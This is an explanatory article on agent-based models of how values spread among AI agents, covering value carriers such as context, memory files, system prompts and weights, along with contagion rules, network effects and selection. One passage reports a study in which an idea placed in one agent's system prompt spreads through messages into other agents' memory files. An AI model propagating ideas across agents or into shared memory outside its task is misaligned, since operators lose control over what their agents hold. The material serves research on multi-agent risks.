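# Agent-based simulation of how values spread through populations of AI systems

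## What an agent-based model is, and what counts as a value in an AI system

An agent-based model is a computer model in which many agents follow stated rules and the behaviour of the population results from their interactions. Researchers use such models to study epidemics, road traffic, markets, crowds and the adoption of new products. The method suits questions about spread because the modeller specifies only what one agent does on meeting another, and the program calculates the result for hundreds or thousands of them. Some researchers now apply it to populations of AI systems, which exchange messages, share files and divide work, and may pass on opinions, aims and preferences as they do so. It is hard to learn how far a value can spread through such a population, or what would stop it, by testing one system at a time.

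### The parts of a model, and one step by hand

In *Introductory Tutorial*, Macal and North (2011) divide a typical agent-based model into agents, the relationships through which they interact, and an environment. A finer division helps when modelling how a value spreads. Each agent has a state, which is everything about it that can change during a run. In the simplest case, the state is a single number, 1 if the agent holds the value and 0 if it does not. A transmission rule determines how an agent's state changes after contact with others, and a contact network determines which agents can influence which others. The modeller must also choose the order in which agents update and a source of random numbers, which represent everything about a contact that the rule leaves out.

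Agent-based modelling has no agreed definition of "agent". Macal and North report that some modellers accept any independent component, while others insist that an agent must adapt. Under the looser definition, a single digit that flips from 0 to 1 can qualify. The AI industry uses the word more narrowly, for a system that acts through software tools, and "AI agent" has that meaning below.

Suppose five agents, A to E, are arranged in a ring, and each one's contacts are its two neighbours. A and C hold the value at the start, and agents that hold it never lose it. An agent without the value adopts it with probability 0.3 if one contact holds it, 0.8 if both do, and 0 if neither does. These numbers are invented. For each agent without the value, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent adopts the value if the number is below its adoption probability.

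| Agent | State before | Contacts holding the value | Probability of adopting | Number drawn | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | none | – | – | 1 |
| B | 0 | A and C | 0.8 | 0.55 | 1 |
| C | 1 | none | – | – | 1 |
| D | 0 | C | 0.3 | 0.21 | 1 |
| E | 0 | A | 0.3 | 0.64 | 0 |

After one step, four agents hold the value. In the table, all five agents update at the same time, based on their old states. If they update one at a time in alphabetical order instead, D has already adopted the value when E's turn comes. E then has two contacts that hold the value, so its probability of adopting rises to 0.8, and the same draw of 0.64 now leads it to adopt. The step ends with five holders instead of four, even though the rule, the network and the random numbers are unchanged.

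In a larger model, the order in which agents update can reverse the result. Nowak and May put players on a grid, where each played the prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours (a game in which each side gains by defecting, although both do better if both cooperate) and then copied the most successful player nearby. Cooperators and defectors coexisted indefinitely. Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, repeated the experiment on a grid of 99 by 99 players with one defector in the middle. They obtained the same lasting patterns when all players updated at once, but when players updated one at a time, every player was defecting within about a hundred generations. Huberman and Glance argued that natural societies seldom have a global clock, so a simulation of them should not have one either. The same argument applies to AI agents that answer messages as they arrive,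 but some multi-agent systems work in rounds, and simultaneous updating may be the right choice for those. Where several agents act within one tick of the clock, modellers often shuffle their order each time so that none gains a lasting advantage from going first.

### Why modellers run a model many times, and when an equation is enough

Different random numbers could have led to a different outcome for the five agents. With simultaneous updating, the chance that nobody adopts is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 10%, and the chance that all three non-holders adopt is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 7%. The average number of holders after the step is 2 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 3.4, which no single run can produce. Because each run is only one draw from a distribution, modellers repeat the simulation with new random numbers until the mean and spread of the results settle, and report both.

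An equation for the population average can often replace the simulation of individual agents, but it usually requires assuming perfect mixing, which means that anyone can meet anyone. In the example, each non-holder would then meet two of the other four agents at random. Both are holders with probability 1/6 and exactly one is with probability 2/3, so a non-holder adopts with probability 0.8 × 1/6 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 1/3. The expected number of holders is 3.0, compared with 3.4 on the ring. The ring gives a higher number because A and C are not neighbours, so all their contacts are with non-holders, which the averaged equation doesn't take into account.

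How much an agent-based model's results differ from an equation's depends on the quantity being measured. In *Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion*, Rahmandad and Sterman (2007) gave an agent-based model and an equation model of a contagious disease the same parameters. The agent-based model had 200 people, two of them infected at the start. They ran it 1,000 times in each of ten conditions, which combined five contact networks with identical or varied individuals. With varied individuals and a few highly connected hubs, infections peaked after 44 days on average, compared with 48 in the equation. That difference is small compared with the variation between runs, since 95% of the peaks fell between day 4 and day 75. The equation did worse on the share of people who ever caught the disease. Its figure of 98% lay inside the range covering 95% of runs in only three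 of the ten conditions. The equation also could not represent early extinction, because it always produces an epidemic for a disease this contagious. In the conditions Rahmandad and Sterman highlight, between 1.8% and 6.8% of the agent-based runs died out because the first few patients happened to recover before infecting enough others.

Bonabeau (2002), in *Agent-Based Modeling*, favours simulating individuals when they respond to thresholds, have memory or have uneven contacts, or when small fluctuations can grow until "averages will not work". Axtell (2000), in *Why Agents?*, sorts the uses of agent-based models by whether equations can be written and solved. If they can be solved, agents only help to present or compute the answer. If they can be written but not fully solved, simulation helps explore them, and for some problems writing equations is not useful. Rahmandad and Sterman point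 out, however, that modelling individual agents takes more computing time, makes results harder to trace to their causes, and uses effort that could have gone into broadening the model.

Nearly all the reasons to use simulation apply when a value starts with one AI agent in a team of six. The population is small, the agents keep notes, the links between them are uneven, and the value's spread depends heavily on whether the first few contacts succeed. An equation may work just as well for a very large, well-mixed population.

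### Belief, value, goal and norm

The AI agents discussed here run on language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that its developer sets by training it on text. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training on chosen examples. The context is all the text the model receives when it produces a reply, including instructions, the conversation so far and any files it has opened. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer or operator puts at the start of the context. A memory file is a text file where an AI agent records notes that it can read later.

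Beliefs, values, goals and norms can all spread among such agents, and they are easy to confuse. A belief, such as "shipping noise harms whales", is about how things are and can be true or false. A value is a lasting disposition to favour some outcomes or actions over others, such as caring about whales across many different tasks. A goal is a particular result that an agent is working towards and can reach or abandon, such as mapping the world's underwater microphones. A norm is a way of acting that members of a group follow and expect one another to follow. For example, a team has a norm if every agent in it comes to add a line about whales to its reports and corrects any that leave it out.

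The difference matters to a modeller because the four change in different ways. Evidence can overturn an agent's belief without changing its values, and a goal disappears once it is achieved, though the value behind it may lead the agent to adopt another. Macal and North treat goals as criteria an agent uses to assess its decisions. Values work in a similar way, but they outlast the task.

The natural way to measure an agent's beliefs is to ask it factual questions in varied wording. Researchers can infer its goals from what it does when it could be doing something else. Measuring a norm requires counting how many agents in the whole group follow it, and finding some sign that they expect each other to comply. Values are harder to measure, and researchers have tried at least four methods.

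The oldest way to measure values is the questionnaire. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models a standard psychological questionnaire that asks respondents how much they resemble the people in a series of short portraits. It yields scores on ten basic values, such as security, benevolence and power. The same models also answered 15,000 questions based on 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit posts, choosing each time among four actions that expressed different values. If both tests measured the same thing, a model's two value profiles should match. The mean correlation between them was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. It was only 0.41 for human participants, so the gap is not unique to language models. Rewording the prompt also changed the questionnaire scores more, by 9.3% on average compared with 2.5% for the choices.

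*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compares models' stated values with actions that express or reject each of 56 values, across 132 scenarios that combine 12 countries with 11 social topics. A simulation that takes its agents' states from questionnaires may therefore track the spread of how models talk about values. Choices on a test are a better guide, but picking an option from a list is still different from acting on it.

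Conduct in real use comes closer to showing a model's values. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) took 700,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and kept the 308,210 that called for judgement more than facts. A language model then labelled the values that each reply stated or demonstrated, which produced a list of 3,307. The paper deliberately defines a value loosely, as any normative consideration that guides a response, so some of the values on the list would not count as lasting dispositions. "Healthy boundaries" turned up disproportionately in relationship advice and "human agency" in discussions of technology, while "transparency" appeared across many contexts. One conversation is therefore weak evidence of a value in the stricter sense, which requires the same trait to recur when the task changes.

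The fourth method is to look at what an AI agent writes down for later. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that, once adopted, lead an agent to pass them on. They used teams of six AI agents working on a shared coding project. At the end of each trial, they warned the agents that their context was about to disappear and gave them one last turn to write to a memory file. A language model then graded each file from 0 to 3 for advocacy of the idea, and only a 3 counted as adoption. They had also tried grading the full record of an agent's behaviour and questioning agents afterwards, but found both noisy. Grading the memory file avoids asking the agent for its opinion, but it can miss cases. One model, DeepSeek V3.2, did not write to memory in the trials of an idea about AI welfare, apparently because it lacked the skill, and was therefore scored as uninfected.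 A single file from the end of one project can show that an idea took hold there, but not that the agent has a disposition that persists across many situations.

### The four carriers of a value

In a simple model, an agent's state is a number, and it doesn't matter where the number is stored. An AI agent can hold a value in four places, or carriers, and some carriers last longer than others.

The context is the most short-lived. A message from another agent can change how the recipient behaves for the rest of a session, but the effect ends when the context is reset, unless something has copied the message elsewhere. Files last across sessions until someone deletes or overwrites them. Standing instructions last until someone edits them, and they appear at the start of every new context, so a value written there returns automatically after each reset. The weights last until the developer retrains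 or replaces the model, and they shape every reply, whatever the context contains.

Papadopoulos and colleagues showed a value moving between carriers. They put the idea in one agent's system prompt and allowed that agent only to send direct messages. The idea passed from the first agent's instructions into other agents' contexts, and in the successful cases those agents wrote it into memory files. In a second set-up, agents met briefly and lost their context between sessions, so the idea could survive only if it was written to a file.

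One number per agent is therefore often too few. A file affects behaviour only when the agent reads it into its context, so an agent can appear free of an idea after a reset and later take it up again from its own notes. A model with a separate entry for each carrier can represent this relapse. If each agent has only a single 0 or 1, the model would count the relapse as a new conversion by another agent. Agents can also share carriers. Several agents may read one file, an operator may give a whole fleet the same system prompt, and every copy of a model can run on the same weights. One edit to a shared carrier changes many agents at once, with no contact between them.

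### Why copies of one model are not independent individuals

Shared weights cause a further difficulty because the agents' responses can't be treated as independent. Two copies of one language model differ only in their context, instructions and files, and in the randomness with which the program picks each word. If a message persuades one copy, it will probably persuade another in the same position, for the same reason. Similarity alone is not an obstacle, since Macal and North note that useful models often contain nearly identical agents.

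Different models can have very similar values. In the choice test of Huang, Qin and colleagues, the value profiles of any two of the ten models correlated at 0.99 or higher, although five models came from American developers and five from Chinese ones. Correlations between pairs of human participants ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. These figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because each person answered about 107 scenarios while most models answered all 15,000 questions, so part of the human spread is sampling noise. The figures also describe average profiles, and two models with the same profile can still disagree on a given question. Still, they don't support the idea that a mixed population of AI agents is as varied as a human one.

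Correlation between agents' responses can make a forecast much less certain. Suppose 100 agents each adopt an idea with probability 0.3. If they respond independently, about 30 adopt it, with a standard deviation of 4.6. If they all respond alike, either all 100 adopt it or none do, so the average is still 30 but the standard deviation is 46. Between these extremes, *n* agents whose responses have a correlation of ρ provide as much information about the average as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent agents. When ρ is 0.1, 100 agents provide about as much information as nine independent ones.

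A simulation can allow for this by first making one random draw for each pairing of a message with an underlying model, which sets how persuasive the message is to all copies of that model. It then makes another draw for each agent.

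## Rules for how one agent changes another

The five agents on the ring followed an invented transmission rule, but researchers can choose from several well-studied rules, most of them devised for people long before language models existed. Some rules treat an opinion as a number that can shift gradually, while others treat it as something an agent either holds or lacks. The same population, with the same contacts between agents, can reach full agreement under one rule and split into permanent camps under another.

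### Averaging

Under the averaging rule, an agent's new opinion is a weighted average of the current opinions in the group:

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xⱼ(t) is agent j's opinion at step t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight agent i gives it. Each agent's weights, including the weight on its own opinion, add up to 1. DeGroot proposed the rule in *Reaching a Consensus* (1974) to describe how a committee might come to agree when its members assign different probabilities to the same unknown quantity.

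Suppose agents A, B and C start at 0, 0.5 and 1, where the number measures how strongly each favours caution over speed. B and C give every agent, including themselves, a weight of one third. A is more confident, and puts two thirds of its weight on its own opinion and one sixth on each of the others. The last two columns of the table show what happens if C becomes stubborn, putting all its weight on its own opinion and staying at 1.

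| Step | A | B | C | A, if C is stubborn | B, if C is stubborn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Without a stubborn agent, the group settles at 0.375. A's starting opinion has half the weight in that result and the other two have a quarter each, because A is more self-confident. If C is stubborn, A and B both end up at 1. Giving C less weight would only delay this, because any agent that still gives C some weight will keep moving towards C's opinion. If A were also stubborn, at 0, B would settle at 0.5 and the three would never agree.

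Averaging leads to consensus whenever every agent can influence every other, directly or through intermediaries, and the weights don't trap the group in a cycle. (Two agents that each adopt the other's opinion outright will swap opinions forever.) This consensus is the rule's main weakness, since real groups often stay divided even when no one is completely immovable. Averaging also can't produce an opinion more extreme than the most extreme one at the start, so it can't represent a group whose members talk one another into a more radical position. Finally, averaging requires a meaningful midpoint between opinions. If one AI agent reports every security flaw it finds and another reports none, it is unclear what an agent halfway between them would do.

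### Bounded confidence

Lasting disagreement appears once agents ignore opinions too far from their own. Bounded-confidence models set a limit, ε, on the distance across which one agent can influence another. In the version by Hegselmann and Krause (2002), all agents update at once, and each moves to the plain average of every opinion within ε of its own, including its own. In the version by Deffuant and colleagues (2000), agents meet in random pairs. If their opinions differ by less than ε, each moves part of the way towards the other:

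xᵢ → xᵢ + μ(xⱼ − xᵢ)

With μ = 0.5, both land on the midpoint. If they differ by more than ε, nothing happens.

Under the Hegselmann–Krause rule, five agents that start with opinions of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 can end up in three camps or in full agreement, depending on ε. With ε = 0.25, the two lowest agents meet at 0.1 and the two highest at 0.9, while the middle agent has no other agent within ε and stays at 0.5. The opinions then stop changing because the camps are 0.4 apart. With ε = 0.35, the middle agent influences the agents at 0.2 and 0.8, which in turn draw the agents at the ends toward the middle. The opinions are 0.1, 0.23, 0.5, 0.77 and 0.9 after one step, and all are 0.5 after five steps.

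The agreement depends on the agent in the middle. Without it, the other four split permanently into two groups, at 0.1 and 0.9, even with ε = 0.35. In larger populations with opinions spread evenly between 0 and 1, the pairwise version ends with roughly 1/(2ε) large clusters, or about five when ε is 0.1 and one when ε is 0.5. This is because each cluster draws in opinions from a distance of about ε on either side.

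A stubborn agent also has less influence here than under plain averaging. If the agent at 1 never moves and ε is 0.25, it gradually pulls the agent at 0.8 to 1 but has no effect on the other three.

The hard cutoff is a problem because a small change in ε can change the outcome. In the five-agent example, raising ε from 0.29 to 0.31 replaces three permanent camps with full agreement, and researchers probably can't measure an agent's tolerance that precisely. A softer rule makes influence decline gradually with distance. Similarly, agents in Axelrod's model of culture are more likely to copy a neighbour the more traits they already share.

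### Copying and thresholds

Many questions about values are closer to yes or no, such as whether an agent will pass on an instruction. The simplest rule for such two-state agents is copying, known as the voter model. At each step, a randomly chosen agent takes on the state of one of its contacts, also chosen at random.

On any finite network where every agent can reach every other, copying continues until all the agents are in the same state. If every agent has the same number of contacts, a meeting between a holder of an idea and a non-holder is equally likely to convert either one, so the expected share of holders stays constant. Since the run can only end with all or none of the agents holding the idea, the chance that all of them hold it equals the initial share of holders. For example, an idea that starts with one agent in a fully connected team of six has a 1/6 chance of spreading to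 the whole team.

Those odds change when some agents have more contacts than others. If five workers communicate only with a coordinator, each worker always copies the coordinator, but the coordinator copies only one worker at a time. An idea's chance of spreading to every agent is then its holders' share of all links, with each link counted once for each agent it connects. The coordinator has five of the ten and each worker has one, so an idea that starts with the coordinator spreads to every agent with probability 1/2, and one that starts with a worker does so with probability 1/10.

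The voter model does not include persuasion or resistance. Agents copy each other at random, so an absurd idea is as likely to spread as a sensible one. The model is therefore most useful as a baseline for how often an idea would take over a small group by luck alone.

In threshold models, agent i adopts a value or behavior once at least θᵢ of its contacts have, and thresholds can differ between agents. Granovetter (1978) illustrates this with a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds for rioting are 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts, each of the others joins in turn, and everyone ends up rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would stop at one person, although the two crowds are almost identical. An observer who sees only the outcome can therefore easily misjudge what the members of a group want.

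A modeller can express an agent's threshold for adopting an idea as a number of contacts who have adopted it or as a fraction of all contacts. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, explain that with a fraction, contacts who have not adopted count against the idea, as when someone deciding whether to litter looks at how many neighbours do and how many don't. With a number, non-adopters have no effect, so an urban legend may become credible after three people have told it, however many others have never mentioned it. For AI agents, the choice depends largely on whether they can see who has not adopted. An agent that reads a shared vote can see who has not endorsed a proposal, while one that receives private messages sees only the endorsements.

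### Epidemic models and the reproduction number

Adopters in a threshold model never stop. Epidemic models allow for agents that lose interest, and they track how long an adopter goes on influencing others. The standard version divides a population of N agents into those that have not adopted (S), those that have adopted and are passing the idea on (I), and those that have stopped passing it on and cannot be converted again (R). In a well-mixed population, the changes in one step are:

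- ΔS = −βSI/N
- ΔI = βSI/N − γI
- ΔR = γI

The parameter β is the number of agents that one adopter would convert per step if nobody else had adopted, and γ is the fraction of adopters that stop in each step. An adopter stays active for 1/γ steps on average, so in a population of non-adopters it converts β/γ others, which is the reproduction number, R₀. Suppose an adopter contacts five agents per step, convinces each with probability 0.1 and stays active for four steps on average. Then β is 0.5, γ is 0.25 and R₀ is 2.

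An idea can spread widely only if R₀ is above 1. With R₀ = 2, the number of active adopters grows until half the population has adopted and then declines, because by then half of each adopter's contacts have already heard the idea. The share that ever adopts, z, satisfies z = 1 − e^(−R₀z), which gives about 80%.

R₀ is an average, so it is a poor predictor of whether any single idea will spread. If the number of agents each adopter converts follows a Poisson distribution (the usual distribution for counts of independent chance events) with a mean of 2, about 20% of ideas that start with a single adopter die out early.

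On a network, an adopter has only a limited number of contacts, and one of them is the agent that converted it. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off between reach and reinforcement*, consider random networks in which each agent has k contacts and stays influential for T steps. If each exposure succeeds with probability p, an adopter converts each of its remaining k − 1 contacts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^T. It converts one agent on average when p reaches

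p* = 1 − (1 − 1/(k − 1))^(1/T)

With four contacts, the threshold p* is 33% if adopters are influential for one step (T = 1) and 7.8% if they are influential for five (T = 5). For AI agents, T depends on the medium that carries the idea. A chat message visible in only one session has a short T. The same words in a shared file may reach an agent's contacts repeatedly, so a much less persuasive idea can spread.

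Some versions return agents to S after they stop, which suits an AI agent that forgets an idea when its context resets and can pick it up again. In all of them, a single exposure can be enough. Sprague and House (2017), in *Evidence for complex contagion models of social contagion from observational data*, found that such models often fail to reproduce real online fads, which rise fast and then fade slowly. A model with social reinforcement fitted better and correctly predicted the peak and duration of the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity stunt that spread through online videos. But we can't always identify the rule from a curve of total adoptions. In the simulations in *Complex Contagion in Social Networks* (Lee, Lazer and Riedl, 2025), reinforced spread looked much like ordinary exponential growth across a wide range of realistic settings with R₀ close to 1.

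### Simple and complex contagion

Centola and Macy call a contagion simple if contact with one source can be enough for adoption, and complex if adoption requires contact with two or more sources. Repeated exposure to one source does not make a contagion complex. A cold is a simple contagion. If each exposure carries a 10% risk, two exposures carry a risk of 1 − 0.9² = 19%, even if both come from the same person. Joining a protest is a complex contagion if people join only after two of their friends have, because one friend asking twice is not enough.

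Centola and Macy give four reasons why people may need several sources. A behaviour may be worthwhile only if others join in, a surprising claim may become credible only when several people repeat it, a new practice may need enough followers to seem legitimate, and excitement can build in a crowd. The credibility argument is the easiest to apply to AI agents, but an agent that counts messages will treat three copies of one model as three sources, even when they endorse a claim after reading the same file and so add little independent evidence.

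The rules differ in their adoption curves, which give the probability that an agent adopts an idea given how many of its contacts already hold it. The table compares four rules for an agent with four contacts, using invented probabilities.

| Contacts holding the idea | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying one contact at random | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Simple contagion, 0.3 per contact | 0 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
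| Strict threshold of two | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reinforced: 0.1 from the first contact, 0.6 from each further one | 0 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Whether a contagion is simple or complex can determine which contact network spreads it best. For example, 1,000 agents might form a ring, each linked to the two nearest agents on either side. An agent adopts an idea once two of its contacts have, and two adjacent agents, numbers 1 and 2, start with it. Agent 3 is linked to both, so it adopts. Agent 4 is linked to agent 2 but not to agent 1, so it adopts one step later, once agent 3 has. The idea spreads the same way in the other direction, so two agents adopt per step and all 1,000 have adopted after 499 steps. This is consistent with the general result of about n/2 steps for n agents in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2018).

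If each agent still has four links but they are assigned at random, the two starting agents, still linked to each other, have three other contacts each. A third agent can adopt the value only if it is linked to both, and in a network of 1,000 agents the chance that any agent is linked to both is below 1%. In nearly every run, the value doesn't spread beyond the two starting agents.

If one contact is always enough to make an agent adopt the idea, it spreads much faster on the random network than on the ring. Each new adopter on the random network can bring in up to three more, while on the ring the idea advances only two places per step in each direction.

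| | Ring | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| One contact is enough | Everyone, in 250 steps | Everyone, usually in about 10 steps |
| Two contacts are needed | Everyone, in 499 steps | Usually stalls at the two starting agents |

The ring is a clustered network, so an agent's contacts tend to be linked to one another. This overlap makes many contacts redundant in a simple contagion, because adopters keep contacting agents that have already adopted. It helps a complex contagion spread by giving agents the second source they need before they adopt.

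Centola and Macy describe this in terms of the width of a bridge, which is the number of ties connecting one neighbourhood to another. On a ring where each agent has *z* contacts, the bridge between neighbouring groups has at most *z*(*z* + 2)/8 ties. If an agent adopts an idea only after *a* of its contacts have, the idea needs a bridge of *a*(*a* + 1)/2 ties to spread. With four contacts and a threshold of two, both formulas give 3, so moving a single tie elsewhere stops the idea at that point, and it can reach the agents beyond only by travelling round the ring the other way. With ten contacts and the same threshold, the bridge has 15 ties and needs only three, so the network can swap many local ties for long-distance ones without blocking the spread.

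The simulations showed a similar pattern on larger grids, where agents had 8 or 48 contacts. When thresholds were low, replacing a moderate share of local ties with random ones sped up complex contagions. Beyond a critical share, the contagions abruptly went from almost always succeeding to almost always failing.

### Centola's experiment with people

Testing this prediction requires changing who is connected to whom while keeping everything else the same, which is rarely possible outside a laboratory. Centola (2010) did this in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* by building an online health community with 1,528 participants. Each participant had a fixed set of six or eight anonymous "health buddies". Participants couldn't talk to their buddies but received an email whenever one of them registered for a particular health forum. Nobody outside the experiment could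 see the forum, so the emails were the only encouragement to join.

Centola ran six trials, each with a pair of networks of 98, 128 or 144 people. One network in each pair was a clustered lattice, and the other was rewired so that everyone had the same number of buddies but connected people had few buddies in common. Each trial began with signals from one randomly chosen starting point and lasted three weeks.

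On average, 53.77% of people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38.26% in the random ones, and the behaviour spread more than four times as fast. People were significantly more likely to register after a second signal than after one. A third signal had a smaller effect, and further signals had no detectable effect, though few people received that many. People who registered after more signals were also more committed. Fewer than 15% of those who registered after one signal ever returned to the forum, compared with more than 30% after two and 40% after three.

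These results are good evidence that reinforcement matters and that clustering can help, but they don't show a strict threshold of two. Each trial had a single starting point, so someone had to register after one signal before anyone could receive a second. A strict threshold would have stopped every trial immediately. Registering was also easy, and the experiment didn't test Centola's expectation that more demanding behaviours, such as dieting or vaccination, would depend even more on clustering.

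### When clustering helps

Adoption after a single contact matters even when it is very rare. Eckles and colleagues took the ring where each agent has four neighbours and replaced the ties between agents two places apart with random ones. With a strict threshold, this would normally block the spread. They then let an agent with only one adopting contact adopt with a small probability q at each step. The idea spreads slowly along the ring until it covers a stretch long enough for two of its random ties to reach the same distant agent. That agent adopts and starts a new stretch.

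With random ties, the time to reach everyone is proportional to √n/q, apart from slowly growing factors, whereas the intact ring takes n/2 steps. In large networks, random ties are therefore faster as long as q shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. In simulations with 1,000 agents, q had to exceed only 0.0074 for random ties to be faster.

Clustering helps spread in Centola's experiment but hinders it in a model that differs only slightly from the strict threshold. Wan and colleagues tried to reconcile such results with a model in which each exposure succeeds with probability p₁ until an agent has met a set number of different adopters, and with probability p₂ after that. They compared clustered rings with random networks across all combinations in which p₂ was at least as large as p₁, and ran each combination 100 times.

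Clustering gave an advantage in only a small range of conditions. Even in the most favourable setting, with ten contacts, a threshold of two and adopters that stayed influential for only one step, clustered networks reached at least five percentage points more of the population than random networks in only 22% of the combinations. The reinforced probability also had to be at least 1.9 times the unreinforced one, and Wan and colleagues note that studies of human peer influence rarely find ratios above two. In most other cases random networks did as well or better, and where both kinds reached everyone, the random ones did so faster.

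This is because random ties reach more new agents, while clustered ties deliver more second contacts to the same agents. Clustering has the advantage when adoption is very unlikely after one contact and very likely after several. That advantage shrinks as adopters stay influential for longer, because even unreinforced exposures eventually succeed if there are enough of them. When adopters remained influential throughout the run, clustering kept a clear advantage only if p₁ was almost exactly zero.

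It is risky to recommend a network structure for AI agents before measuring how they respond to a single contact. Splitting a large population into tightly connected teams could slow an idea that spreads after one message but sustain one that needs repeated confirmation. A lasting record in shared files would weaken either effect.

### What the rules assume about AI agents

All these rules leave out the content of the message. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026), which measured adoption curves in two language models, describes the classical approach as "a fixed rule applied regardless of the content or source of the information". This is slightly unfair about sources, because DeGroot's weights can favour one agent over another. But the weight is the same whether the trusted agent offers a careful argument or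 an obvious error. A modeller can give each idea its own p or θ, which helps when the message stays the same but not when agents rewrite it as they pass it on, because the version that reaches the tenth agent may be more persuasive than the original or express a different value.

The rules also stay the same throughout a run. In the averaging rule in *Lecture 5* (Wolitzky, 2022), for example, the weights are constant over time. But an AI agent's values are stored in the same places as much of what determines how it responds to a message. A note in its memory file that other agents have been unreliable, or an edit to its system prompt, can make it reject messages it would have accepted the day before. The spreading value may itself be about whom to trust. An agent that comes to value agreement with its team will probably adopt the team's next idea more readily, so the spread of one value changes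 the transmission rule for others. A fixed rule is easiest to defend for a short run in which the agents keep the same model weights, instructions and notes.

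## Selection and inheritance across generations of agents

Under all the rules described so far, an agent changes through contact with others. A value can also become more common without any agent changing its values. Suppose an operator runs ten AI agents, duplicates the ones that finish tasks fastest and shuts down the slowest. If the fast agents tend to put speed before caution, that preference will become more common. Training can have the same effect, because a developer who trains a new model on the old model's best-rated answers also passes on whatever values those answers express.

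In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) argue that AI agents in real use will evolve because they meet the three standard conditions for evolution. The agents vary because they run on different models and prompts. They pass behaviour on, from one agent to another or from an older model to a newer one. Users and developers keep the agents that do their tasks well. Some simulations, such as the Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs, combine selection with contagion by letting agents' messaging strategies evolve while their beliefs spread through contact.

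The values an AI agent passes on depend on what the operator copies. If the operator copies the system prompt but gives each new agent an empty memory file, the new agents don't inherit a value that the original had recorded only in its memory file.

### The Price equation

In 1970, George Price published an equation that splits the change in a population's average into two parts. Let zᵢ be 1 if agent i holds the value and 0 if it doesn't. Let wᵢ be the number of copies agent i leaves in the next generation, counting itself if it stays, and let Δzᵢ be the difference between the average z of those copies and the agent's own. With bars for population averages, the equation is:

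Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The first term is the effect of selection, which is positive if holders leave more copies than other agents. The second is the effect of imperfect copying, including mutation.

Suppose four of ten agents hold a value, and holders leave 1.5 copies each on average while the others leave one. Each group then leaves six copies, so the share of holders rises from 0.40 to 0.50. In the equation, w̄ is 12/10 = 1.2. The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages, or 0.6 − 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.12. Dividing the covariance by w̄ gives the increase of 0.10.

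If a tenth of the holders' copies lose the value, perhaps because the operator rewords the system prompt each time, the average of w × Δz is 0.4 × 1.5 × (−0.1) = −0.06. The second term is then −0.05, and the share reaches only 0.45. The table continues both cases, assuming that non-holders' copies never gain the value.

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of holders, all copies faithful | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
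| Share of holders, a tenth of their copies lose the value | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

If copying is faithful, a value that gets its holders copied more often eventually spreads to the whole population. If a tenth of the holders' copies lose the value, its share levels off at 0.70, because holders gain less from their advantage as they become common and compete mostly with one another. If more than a third of their copies lost the value, it would die out despite the advantage.

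The Price equation holds for any population because it is an accounting identity. It can't predict how many copies each agent will leave, so a modeller has to measure or assume that number for every generation. A positive covariance between holding a value and leaving copies doesn't show that the value caused the extra copies, since its holders might happen to run on a faster model.

### Chance in small populations

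The calculation above gives averages, and in a small population chance can easily outweigh selection. Suppose the operator keeps ten agents, four of them holders, and fills each place with a random draw from the copies. With faithful copying, each place has a 0.5 chance of going to a holder. The number of holders still fails to rise in 38% of runs, and it falls in 17%. The standard deviation of the holders' new share is 0.16, larger than the 0.10 that selection adds. With 1,000 agents, it would be 0.016.

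Geneticists call this random change drift, and it matters most while a value is rare. Suppose one agent in a population of ten holds a value. The operator copies one agent at a time, choosing any given holder 1.5 times as often as any given non-holder, and each copy replaces an agent picked at random. The value then has a chance of (1 − 1/1.5)/(1 − 1/1.5¹⁰), or about 34%, of spreading to all ten agents, so it usually disappears despite its advantage. With no advantage, it would still have a 10% chance of spreading to all ten, as in the voter model.

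Drift can be strong even in a large population of AI agents if many agents share the same carrier of values, such as a system prompt. If 1,000 agents run on ten system prompts and the operator copies and deletes whole prompts, the population drifts like a population of ten agents.

### Biases in whom and what agents copy

Agents that learn from others may also favour certain examples. In the 1970s and 1980s, Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman, and later Boyd and Richerson, adapted the mathematics of population genetics to culture and worked out the effects of such biases.

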